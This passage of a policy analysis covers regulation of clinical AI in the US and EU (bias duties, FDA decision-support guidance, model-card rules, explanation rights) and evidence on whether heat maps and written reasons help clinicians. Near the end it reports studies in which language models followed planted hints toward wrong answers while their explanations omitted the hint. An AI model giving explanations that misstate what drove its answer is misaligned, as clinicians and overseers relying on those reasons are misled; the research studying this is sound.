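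Under the provision, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, a hospital must not discriminate through its use of these tools. It must make continuing "reasonable efforts" to identify tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. For each tool it identifies, it must make reasonable efforts to mitigate the risk of discrimination. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *Section 1557 Patient Care Decision Support Tools*, hospitals have had to comply with all three requirements since 1 May 2025.

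The rule covers paper flowcharts as well as software, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*. A hospital still using the old race-adjusted kidney equation on a pocket card would therefore have to identify it.

The duty to identify covers most clinical scores, including a sepsis score that uses the patient's age. Software that uses only the pixels of a chest X-ray has no input that measures race, so the hospital probably doesn't have to identify it, even though such a model can infer race from the image. The general ban on discrimination still applies to that software.

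HHS did not define "reasonable efforts" by a number or a test. In the explanation that accompanies the rule, it lists what it may consider:

- the hospital's size and resources;
- whether the hospital used the tool as the developer intended or adapted it;
- whether the developer had given it information about possible discrimination;
- whether it has a process for evaluating the tools it adopts.

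HHS would probably expect a large hospital with its own data scientists to do more than read the supplier's brochure. The hospital could ask the supplier for results by patient group, count missed cases among its own patients and, if it found a gap between groups, lower the alarm threshold or add a manual check. A small rural hospital might satisfy HHS by asking the supplier relevant questions about bias and keeping the answers.

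The provision remains in force. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule that dealt with gender identity but left the duties on decision tools in place. The eCFR's *Title 45* still included the surrounding part of the code on 13 July 2026.

The Office for Civil Rights receives and investigates complaints under section 1557, according to Leavitt Group's *HHS FAQs on Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Final Rule*, but it does not appear to have announced a penalty or settlement over a biased decision tool. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, meaning practices that harm one group more than another without any intent to discriminate. Bias in clinical software is nearly always unintentional in this way. Patients can sue, but they would first have to learn that a tool had scored them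 and that it worked worse for people like them, which usually only the hospital or the supplier could find out.

#### State law

State laws on bias can be stricter or looser than federal law. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act has been in force since 1 January 2026 and applies to developers as well as hospitals. It forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group, and a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove intent. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, and must first give the offender 60 days to correct the violation. A Texas hospital therefore doesn't break this law if its sepsis score unintentionally misses more cases among Black patients, even if the hospital never checks for the disparity.

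California has a more strictly worded law, but it applies to health insurers and does not cover a hospital's own clinical scores. Since January 2025, insurers there that use AI to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary must ensure that the AI does not discriminate "directly or indirectly" in breach of state or federal law.

### Documenting the data

Developers and hospitals often can't test for bias because the people who assembled the data did not record who was in them. STANDING Together, an international project led from Birmingham in England, consulted more than 350 people from 58 countries and made 29 recommendations to address this problem. Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2025) published them in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*.

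Eighteen of the recommendations are for those who create or maintain a data set. They should explain in plain language why the data set exists, where the records came from and whom it includes or leaves out. They should also state how they recorded characteristics such as ethnicity, which ones are missing and why, and what errors or biases they know of. An entry for ethnicity could come from the patient or from a receptionist's guess, and a subgroup analysis based on guesses may miss a real gap.

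The other eleven are for people who use the data to build or test a product. They should name in advance the groups at risk of worse care in the intended setting, compare performance for those groups, report any differences and say what they did about them. Naming the groups beforehand makes it harder for a developer to run twenty comparisons and publish only the reassuring ones. It also brings in groups that a standard list would miss. For sepsis, these might be people who don't speak the language used on the ward, because they can't easily tell a nurse that they feel worse.

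The recommendations are voluntary, and their weakness is that a hospital does the work of documenting its records carefully while developers elsewhere get most of the benefit. Very detailed documentation can also help an attacker identify people in tiny groups, so a curator may have to combine some categories. Still, the recommendations give developers a concrete way to prepare for Article 10 while the European standards are unfinished.

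### What the public record shows

The FDA publishes a summary for most devices it clears, so outsiders can check what makers disclose. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) covers the summaries for 692 AI devices authorised between 1995 and 2023. Only 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of study patients, 18.4% reported age, and fewer than 1% gave any information on income, education or similar circumstances.

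Those figures describe an earlier period, and some of the devices date from long before the FDA had any advice on AI. They also record only whether a summary described the patients, not whether it reported how well the software worked for each group. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring that. It covers 903 devices listed by August 2024, and the summaries described a clinical performance study for 505 of them. Of those 505, 145 (28.7%, or 16% of all 903) gave data by sex and 117 (23.2%, or 13% of all 903) addressed age groups.

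The public summaries can't prove that most makers failed to check for bias. In a 510(k), the maker writes the summary, while the test reports go into a much longer file that the FDA keeps confidential because it contains trade secrets. The FDA's draft guidance directs developers to put the details of their test data in the performance testing section of the application. A reviewer may therefore have read a full table of results by age and sex that the public has never seen. Instead of a summary, some makers file a short statement promising to supply safety information on request.

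For many devices, the confidential file probably holds no such table either. Windecker and colleagues found that 218 summaries (24.1%) explicitly said the maker had done no clinical performance study. Some of these products may not need one. For example, engineers can partly test software that reduces noise in a scan on artificial objects.

The summary doesn't help a hospital choose software, whether the product was untested or the result was undisclosed. Before signing a contract, the hospital can write to the supplier and ask for sensitivity and specificity by group, with the number of patients behind each figure. The answer would help it show "reasonable efforts" under section 1557. The FDA could solve much of the problem by publishing the subgroup results it already receives. Its draft guidance moves in this direction, with a sample public summary that includes a model card, a short standard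 description of a model's purpose, data, performance and limits.

### Should there be a maximum gap?

None of these rules sets a general limit on how much worse clinical AI may perform for one group than for another. Article 10 requires "appropriate" measures against bias, and section 92.210 requires "reasonable" ones. The FDA's draft recommends reporting results for subgroups but doesn't specify what difference would be too large.

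The closest thing to a limit on bias is for pulse oximeters, which usually don't use AI. These fingertip clips measure blood oxygen and tend to overestimate it in people with dark skin. In January 2025 the FDA proposed in a draft guidance that makers who want to claim equal performance should show that the average error differs between skin-tone groups by no more than 1.5 percentage points when blood oxygen is above 85%, and by no more than 3.5 points when it is between 70% and 85%. That guidance is not final either, and Taylor reported that it is among the agency's second-tier priorities for fiscal 2027. It matters for clinical AI because many sepsis scores use the oximeter's reading as an input, so errors in the reading can make the scores wrong.

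With a numerical limit on bias, a maker would know before the study what it had to achieve, and reviewers would treat similar products alike. Hospitals with no statisticians would get some protection without having to negotiate it. US employment law has long used a similar rule of thumb, under which officials look more closely if an employer selects people from one group at less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group.

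The main practical objection is that checking compliance takes many patients. Suppose a sepsis score's sensitivity were allowed to differ by at most 5 percentage points between two groups, and its true sensitivity were 90% in both. To measure the gap with a margin of error of 5 points, the maker would need about 280 cases of sepsis in each group. If 5% of patients have sepsis and 6% of patients belong to the smaller group, the maker would have to test about 93,000 patients. If regulators relaxed the test by failing only products with a statistically significant gap, makers could pass by testing fewer people.

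A limit on only the gap between groups could also reward makers for worsening results in the better-served group, and it could keep a useful product off the market. For example, doctors might miss 20% of cases in one group and 35% in another without the software, but 12% and 18% with it. Both groups would benefit, and the gap would shrink from 15 points to 6, but a 5-point limit would still forbid the product. Regulators would also have to choose between fairness measures that conflict when disease rates differ between groups.

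These objections are strong against a single number for all of medicine but weaker against limits for one type of product. When the FDA creates a device type for sepsis scores, it could require a minimum sensitivity in every major group as a special control. This would give makers no reason to worsen results for the better-served group, and a minimum of 80% would have allowed the software in the example. Small groups would still supply few test cases, but makers of competing products could share the cost of a common test set, as long as none of them had trained on it.

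## What explanation must be given, and to whom?

A nurse who sees that a patient with pneumonia has a sepsis score of 87 may want to know who built the software, which patients' data they used, and how many cases it misses. Providing this information is called transparency, and one leaflet can do it for every patient on the ward. The nurse may also want to know why this patient scored 87, for example because the patient's pulse had risen for six hours while their blood pressure fell. This is called an explanation, and the software has to produce a new one for each patient.

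A supplier can always choose to be transparent about a model, but it can't always explain how the model works. In its draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA contrasts a simple decision tree, which a user can generally follow, with a deep neural network, which a user may never completely understand even with full information on its inputs and internal weights. The agency doesn't bar such networks from the market, but it suggests that makers test whether users can find, understand and apply the information they receive. It expects more difficulty when users have little training, the decision is urgent, the model has no evident biological mechanism or updates keep changing the model.

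Most rules for clinical AI in both the United States and the EU call only for transparency. The rules that call for explanations either cover few clinical products or matter only to makers who want to avoid a regulator's review.

### Clinicians

US device law does not oblige makers to explain each output to a clinician, but it rewards those who do. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took some decision support software out of the definition of a medical device, so its makers need no FDA authorisation. The software must meet four conditions:

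- **Inputs:** it does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements.
- **Medical information:** it displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as facts from a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- **Recommendations to professionals:** it supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
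- **Independent review:** it is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, and so not rely primarily on it when deciding about a patient.

The FDA's final guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets these conditions. The condition on inputs alone excludes a lot of software. The capsule software fails this condition because it analyses images. A single potassium result counts as medical information, but hourly pulse and oxygen readings form a pattern, so software that uses them to detect a deteriorating patient is a device.

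The FDA recommends that makers satisfy the independent-review condition by stating the software's purpose, users and patients, and by listing its inputs, how to obtain them and why they matter. They should also describe in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm, so that clinicians can judge whether the results apply to their own patients. Beyond this transparency about the software, the FDA asks that each output come with relevant facts about the patient, including any missing or unexpected data. It says clinicians will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the software applied its logic to the patient. Makers may use other methods, but the FDA wants a plain-language account of the basis for recommendations even if the software is proprietary.

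Two software examples from the guidance show where the boundary is. Both are for non-urgent decisions and give the clinician a list of options.

| What the clinician receives | Treatment options for kidney failure | Follow-up options after a mammogram |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, users and patients | Clear | Clear |
| Inputs | A clear list, with data quality requirements | Too little detail to know what the software considers |
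| Development and testing | A plain description, and the practice guidelines behind the options | A training set of 100,000 cases from 10 sites, but no details of breast density, ethnicity or the independence of the test data |
| This patient | How the patient's details match the guidelines, and what the record lacks | No information on which variables mattered most |
| Legal status | Not a device | Device |

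A kidney specialist who doubts the first list can check the patient's results against the guideline's criteria. With the second list, a doctor knows that the training set was large, but not whether it included enough women with dense breasts, or whether the patient's age or last report prompted the advice.

Software that fails the independent-review condition can still be sold if the FDA clears it. The maker of the mammogram software can apply for a 510(k), and the FDA will then judge the software's test results without requiring that doctors be able to follow its reasoning. A company can sell a well-explained model without showing the FDA any evidence, but accepting explanations in place of evidence makes sense only if clinicians have the time and knowledge to check the explanations.

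#### Single recommendations

In its 2022 guidance the FDA said that software had to offer a list of options to be excluded from the definition of a device, and that software giving a single specific answer was a device. The law firm Covington notes that developers therefore seemed to need a list even if only one option was clinically appropriate. In January 2026 the FDA announced that it does not intend to enforce device requirements on software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets all the other conditions for exclusion. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

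The FDA has chosen not to act against software that gives a single recommendation, but it kept its interpretation of the statute, so the software is still legally a device and the agency could reverse its choice. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, another law firm's commentary, overstates the change by describing it as letting such software count as non-device software. Covington also points out that the FDA has not defined how a developer should decide that only one option is appropriate. In practice developers will make that judgement themselves, and they have an obvious interest in the answer.

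#### Time-critical decisions

The FDA holds that software for critical, urgent decisions cannot meet the independent-review condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for the review. It also expects urgency to worsen automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's advice too readily. A sepsis alarm is therefore a device, however well its alerts are explained. The FDA's examples also include software it does not regulate, which predicts a patient's risk of future heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicted an event in the next 24 hours, it would be a device under full oversight.

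In 2022 the FDA attached this restriction to the condition on recommendations, and critics objected that the statute contained no such limit. The FDA moved it to the independent-review condition in the January 2026 revision, then reissued the guidance on 29 January to delete a leftover reference. Covington considers the overall policy unchanged.

Cooley objects that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their working day, and that the FDA's only citation on automation bias is a 2004 article from an aerospace institute. The article is weak evidence, but the FDA's main argument hardly depends on it, since someone with two minutes to act can't read a validation study. The vagueness of "time-critical" is a bigger problem. The guidance treats a 24-hour prediction as urgent and a 90-day prediction of death after a lung transplant as not urgent, so a developer whose software predicts events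 two weeks ahead has to guess which applies.

#### Could a chatbot's written reasons be enough?

Covington notes that the guidance does not deal with AI chatbots for clinicians. Suppose a kidney specialist types in a patient's details, and a chatbot recommends a treatment and gives reasons. The reasons help her review the recommendation independently only if she can check them against something outside the chatbot. If the chatbot names the guideline and its date, links to the passage, lists the laboratory results it used and flags the missing ones, she can check its reasons much as she would check the kidney failure software in the table. A persuasive argument alone does not let her do this. A language model produces both its answer and its reasons by predicting text, so a fluent justification may have little to do with what produced the recommendation.

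Another of the FDA's examples suggests the agency would be strict. Software that ranks depression treatments using published studies is a device if it does not supply the full study reports or identify the studies that best match the patient. A chatbot built to retrieve named guidelines and studies could meet that standard, but a general chatbot probably couldn't. Its maker would also have to describe the training data well enough for the specialist to judge whether they represent her patients, and show test results relevant to whatever she asked. A chatbot that advises patients would not be exempt even if it gave written reasons, because the exclusion covers only recommendations to professionals.

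### Buyers and users

Hospital committees that choose software usually have more time than a nurse on the ward. They mostly need transparency, because their choice will affect thousands of future patients.

#### The FDA's example model card

The FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices includes an example of a model card, which a maker could put in its public summary or its labelling. The card begins with the device's name, version, date and type of model. It then covers:

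- the intended users, patients and setting, the inputs and outputs, and how much the device automates;
- accuracy, with 95% confidence intervals, and known biases, failure modes and gaps in the data;
- risks, how to test the device locally, and how the maker monitors and updates it;
- the sources, size and representativeness of the development data.

A model card for a sepsis score might report a sensitivity of 80%, state that the test data contained no patients on dialysis, and include instructions for checking the score on the hospital's own records before switching it on. A committee could use all of this information, but a nurse could not learn from it why one patient scored 87.

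The FDA based its example model card on research with users and suggests that digital versions let readers expand the sections they want. But it does not require a model card, and it warns makers not to treat the example as a template.

#### The health-record rule and its repeal

A binding US rule, HTI-1, went further. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, finalised it in December 2023, and HHS (2023) presented it as the first of its kind on algorithm transparency. ONC runs a certification programme for electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. By HHS's count, certified software supported care at more than 96% of US hospitals.

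HTI-1 applied to predictive tools that developers supplied as part of certified software. DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023) notes that the rule defined predictive tools without regard to risk or intended use. The rule could therefore cover tools that Congress had excluded from device law. From January 2025, developers had to make 31 "source attributes" available, including who built and paid for the tool, its intended and out-of-scope uses, its training data, its known risks and its performance. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), users had to be able to see a plain-language description directly on screen, by drilling down or through a link.

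In December 2025 ONC proposed a deregulatory rule, HTI-5, that would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and dropped the AI model cards, Healthcare Dive reported. The final rule, released on 26 October 2026, removed only 14 criteria and revised seven, according to Vaidya (2026) in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. It still dropped the model cards. It also ended developers' duties to manage the risks of their predictive tools and to keep that work up to date, as Pennic (2026) explains in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The change takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, so the old duties still apply in early December.

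ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the rule. Some commenters pointed out that the real readers were the hospital staff who buy software and oversee its safety. That objection seems right, because low use at the bedside is a good reason to take a card off the nurse's screen but a weak reason to stop giving it to the committee that chooses the tool. The estimated saving of $1.55 billion doesn't settle the matter either, because it covers the whole rule, not just the model cards.

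The appeal to the FDA is also weaker than it sounds, because much decision support software falls outside the agency's review. Nonalgorithmic concludes that only the discrimination rule now protects patients from such tools. This slightly overstates the loss of protection, because a tool that hides the basis of its recommendations is no longer excluded from the definition of a device. But a maker that considers its tool excluded files no application, so the FDA may never learn what the maker disclosed.

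The repeal also makes the discrimination rule, section 1557, harder for hospitals to follow, because they will no longer be able to rely on finding the developer's account of the training data. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and ask for them again with every model update. A large hospital system can probably insist on such a clause, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and may not get one, and it has fewer staff to test the tool itself.

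#### Instructions for use in the EU

Under Article 13 of the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must design them so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks and oversight measures, and, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups of people. The instructions need to cover the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so a provider whose system offers no explanations doesn't clearly breach the article.

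Article 14 requires human oversight. The provider must enable the people overseeing the system to understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. The article mentions interpretation tools as one aid but doesn't prescribe any. A hospital using a sepsis score would need staff who know when the score is unreliable and have the authority to ignore it. These duties start in August 2028 for medical devices.

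### Patients

The strongest legal right to an explanation in the EU comes from data protection law. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a person subject to certain automated decisions can obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice interpreted those words on 27 February 2025 in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. She asked how the agency had reached that result.

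The Court held that the agency had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It could be enough to tell her how far a change in her personal data would have changed the result. This kind of explanation, which covers a single output, is easy to apply to medicine. A hospital could tell a patient that the software placed her in the non-urgent group mainly because of her normal blood pressure and her age, and that a systolic pressure below 100 would have moved her up.

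Few hospital patients can currently use this right. It covers only decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, and a clinician usually decides how to act on the software's output. If an alarm brings a nurse to the bedside and a doctor then prescribes antibiotics, the software has not made the decision alone. But in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the Court treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself if a lender draws strongly on it. A patient could make the same argument about triage software whose rankings staff almost never change.

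Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers adverse to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, it doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it looks well suited to hospitals.

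But Article 86 applies only to systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. Most medical AI is high-risk because it is a regulated product, rather than because Annex III lists it, so Article 86 does not cover it. The main clinical exception is emergency patient triage, which is on the list. A patient whom AI triage sends home from an emergency department could therefore ask the hospital for an explanation, but a patient whose sepsis the ward software missed could not. The high-risk rules for Annex III systems start on 2 December 2027.

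Doctors already have to explain a diagnosis and a proposed treatment to their patients, and they can justify prescribing antibiotics without knowing how the score works. This duty helps a patient much less when the alarm did not go off, because nobody made a decision that a doctor could later explain. The patient can still obtain the score under the GDPR, since it is her personal data.

US federal law gives patients no general right of this kind. Some states instead require providers to disclose that they used AI. California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, applies when a hospital, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to produce messages about a patient's clinical information. Each message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. The notice must stay visible throughout an online chat and come at both the start and the end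 of an audio message. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt.

Any message that a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed is also exempt. If a doctor glances at an AI-drafted reply about the woman's blood results and presses send, no one has to tell her that AI wrote it. The exemption encourages review but can't ensure that the review is careful. The law also doesn't cover sepsis scores, because they aren't sent to the patient. Texas has a broader rule here. Since September 2025, practitioners who use AI for diagnosis have had to tell their patients. Neither state requires the notice to include reasons.

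### Regulators and trade secrets

Regulators can see much more than doctors, hospitals or patients. In the EU, a provider of high-risk AI must prepare technical documentation on the system's general logic, its main design choices, what it optimises for and the data behind it. For medical devices, the notified body may examine the training and test data where necessary, and may ask for access to the trained model and its parameters if other means of checking have failed. National authorities can demand the source code, but only if they need it to assess compliance and if testing or audits have proved insufficient. These bodies must all protect trade secrets.

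In the United States, anyone can use the Freedom of Information Act to request the full 510(k) file that the FDA's reviewers read, but the agency removes trade secrets and confidential commercial information before releasing it. Federal officials who disclose trade secrets without authority commit a crime.

Secrecy can also hide what a regulator finds after a product is in use. Nonalgorithmic describes records of WISeR, a Medicare prior authorisation pilot that uses AI to help decide whether Medicare will pay for a treatment. In the pilot's first three months, the agency that runs Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six suppliers for problems including late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials, without announcing it publicly. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised the share to 84%. The public learned this only because the Electronic Frontier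 Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records. WISeR handles payment and is not clinical AI, but a hospital could be equally unaware of complaints about its sepsis score.

In the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, the Court ruled that the GDPR does not allow a general exclusion like Austria's, which generally denied access if it would reveal a trade secret. A company that claims secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. A supplier of triage software could therefore not refuse a patient's request simply by calling the information proprietary.

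Trade secrets matter most for transparency, because they can cover the training data, the test results and the design of the model. They are a weaker reason for refusing to explain one output. Publishing a deep neural network's weights would hardly help a patient or doctor understand the result. The Court suggested describing how different data would change the result, which requires no weights or code. A hospital with access to the software could enter the woman's record again with a lower pulse or a normal blood test and see whether the 87 falls.

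## Do explanations help clinicians catch wrong advice?

Some US and EU rules rely on clinicians to spot bad recommendations. An explanation helps them do so only if it reflects what actually produced the output and they act on it. Researchers have tested both conditions, mostly with heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced an output, and with the written reasons language models give for their answers.

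### Heat maps

A typical image model reduces a chest X-ray to a coarse grid, say 10 cells by 10, and records how strongly each of about 1,000 learned features appears in each cell. To score the X-ray for fluid around the lungs, it averages each feature over the grid, multiplies the averages by weights learned in training and adds the results. Grad-CAM, a widely used way of making heat maps, applies the same weights to each cell separately and colours the cells with the highest totals. In a model of this design, the score equals the average of the 100 cell totals plus a constant, so the map shows where the score came from but gives no independent evidence that the score is right.

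In 2022 Adriel Saporta and colleagues compared seven heat-map methods with radiologists on 10 conditions, including lung lesions and enlarged hearts, according to Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*. *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) reports that two radiologists outlined each finding on X-rays from Stanford, and three others marked the same images to show how closely experts agree. All seven methods matched the outlines less well than the second group of radiologists did, and the gap was widest for small or irregularly shaped findings. Pranav Rajpurkar, who helped lead the study, said in Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* that the maps could not yet validate a model's individual decisions.

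In November 2026, *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) repeated the comparison on 520 findings from the same collection and found that the gap remained. It counted a hit when the hottest point of the map fell inside the outline. Radiologists who marked a single point hit 88.8% of the time. Grad-CAM hit 57.5% of the time on one standard type of model and 38.1% on another.

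Even when a heat map marks the right place, that can mean little. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, drew a box around the hottest part of each heat map, then moved the box elsewhere on the image without changing its size. For enlarged hearts, the moved box could match the radiologist's box every time, because the heart is always in roughly the same place. On the Stanford X-rays, the real heat maps beat the moved boxes on only two of eight findings.

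A heat map can also cover the right spot for the wrong reason. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and a model trained on treated patients can learn to recognise the tube. Its heat map would highlight the area beside the collapsed lung, where a radiologist would have drawn the outline, but the model would miss untreated patients. To check whether a map reflects the model's calculation, testers have to cover parts of the image and see whether the model's score falls most where the map is hottest. Qiu's new kind of map overlapped better with radiologists' boxes than Grad-CAM in some comparisons, but it did worst on this test.

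Explanation maps could still help doctors if odd-looking maps tended to accompany wrong outputs. Chapagai and colleagues checked this on 25,554 X-rays from the hospital that supplied the training data, from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the models' reported findings were false alarms. For each finding, the researchers measured how strongly the map concentrated on the chest. This measure distinguished correct findings from false alarms with an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.54 in five of six comparisons, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, and 0.62 in the sixth, for one model in Hanoi. The model's own confidence did better in nearly every case, with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.69.

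In Hanoi, 57% of that model's reported findings were wrong. Keeping the more confident half cut the figure to 42%, while keeping the half with the most chest-centred maps cut it only to 50%. Checking whether a map centres on the chest is a coarse test, since the colour can lie inside the chest and still cover the wrong lung, but a radiologist reading a new patient's X-ray has no outline to compare the map with either. False alarms mostly come with plausible maps because something in the chest resembled the disease.

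### What clinicians do with wrong advice

Automation bias can be strong even when the advice comes without an explanation. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for suspicion of cancer, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers' accuracy was 79.7% when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers invented the suggestions, so the experiment measures deference to supposed AI advice, not how often a real product misleads radiologists.

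In a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether heat maps reduce this deference. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states between April 2022 and January 2023. According to The Hospitalist, each clinician read nine cases of acute respiratory failure, with the patient's symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. For each case they judged separately whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. Two cases had no AI advice and served as a baseline, six came with a model's predictions, and one came with advice from an imaginary colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see a heat map with each prediction and 231 to see the prediction alone.

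Some predictions came from a standard model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, describe one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. The researchers made these maps obviously wrong and expected clinicians to notice and ignore the prediction.

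Baseline accuracy was 73%. The table shows how far it moved, in percentage points.

| Advice | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With three judgements per patient, a loss of 11.3 points means about one extra mistake for every three patients. The heat maps reduced the loss by only 2.2 points, which was not statistically significant. Most of the loss was in specificity, so clinicians were accepting diagnoses that the patients did not have.

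Nearly 67% of the participants did not know that AI models could be systematically biased, Healthcare Dive reported, so many may not have been looking for a fault. The clinicians were younger than average and answered a web survey, with no patient in front of them. On a real ward, they would have more information about the patient but probably less time to study a heat map. These limitations don't justify assuming that a heat map is enough to help clinicians catch wrong advice, because the study tested unusually bad maps on the kind of clinicians who treat these patients.

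Heat maps may not add much to good advice either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

### Written reasons from language models

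Written medical reasoning looks easier to check than a coloured patch on an image. To check whether the reasoning reflects what produced the answer, testers change the question and see whether the answer and the reasoning change too.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) is the most convincing medical test of whether models' explanations mention what influenced their answers. The researchers gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and the models answered 86–92% correctly. When the researchers added a line stating that a particular wrong option was correct, ChatGPT chose that option in 74% of cases, Claude in 80% and Gemini in 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, and those of the other two almost never did.

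The hint was crude, and a model trained to follow instructions might treat it as an instruction. But a referral letter with a mistaken diagnosis could have a similar effect. If the model adopts the diagnosis and its explanation lists only the patient's symptoms, a doctor will think the model based the diagnosis on those symptoms. Outside medicine, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic found the same problem in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hints it had used only about a quarter of the time.

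Other tests delete the facts that a model cited and ask the question again. Afolabi and colleagues had each model give up to five steps of reasoning, each quoting a few words of the question, and then blacked out one quotation at a time. The answer changed in only about 10% of cases. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test with 150 questions and six models, mostly open-weight, and found that deleting a cited clinical concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time. Both teams conclude that many of the stated reasons did not determine the answer.

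That conclusion goes further than the deletion tests allow. If a patient has a fever, a cough and a shadow on the lung, deleting the fever shouldn't change a diagnosis of pneumonia, though a careful doctor would still cite it. Bolla and colleagues found that deletions changed correct answers less often than wrong ones (21.2% against 39.8%), and they suggest that models reach correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. A simpler explanation is that a model that is unsure of its answer may switch when any words change, or even when it gets the same question twice. Their figures fit this, because the more consistently a model answered a repeated question, the less it was affected by deletions.

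Afolabi and colleagues also report that deleting steps turned wrong answers right at a higher rate than it turned right answers wrong. For ChatGPT, the rate of corrected answers is based on only the 8 questions it first got wrong, and its overall accuracy fell by 2 points after the deletions.

Bolla and colleagues found that pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. Much of this mismatch may be a matter of wording, because one model's lists of concepts overlapped by only 3–14% when the researchers asked it the same question ten times.

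#### Doctors with a language model's advice

Doctors often fail to use good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial, published in 2024, in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored a median of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians with only conventional resources. A clinician's review can therefore remove correct advice as well as wrong advice.

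The format of the advice also matters. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared three kinds of output in a randomised experiment with radiologists. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points compared with no AI and about 7 compared with a diagnosis alone. This is the best evidence here that written reasons help doctors. But the experiment measured average accuracy, which persuasive reasons will raise whenever the model is usually right.

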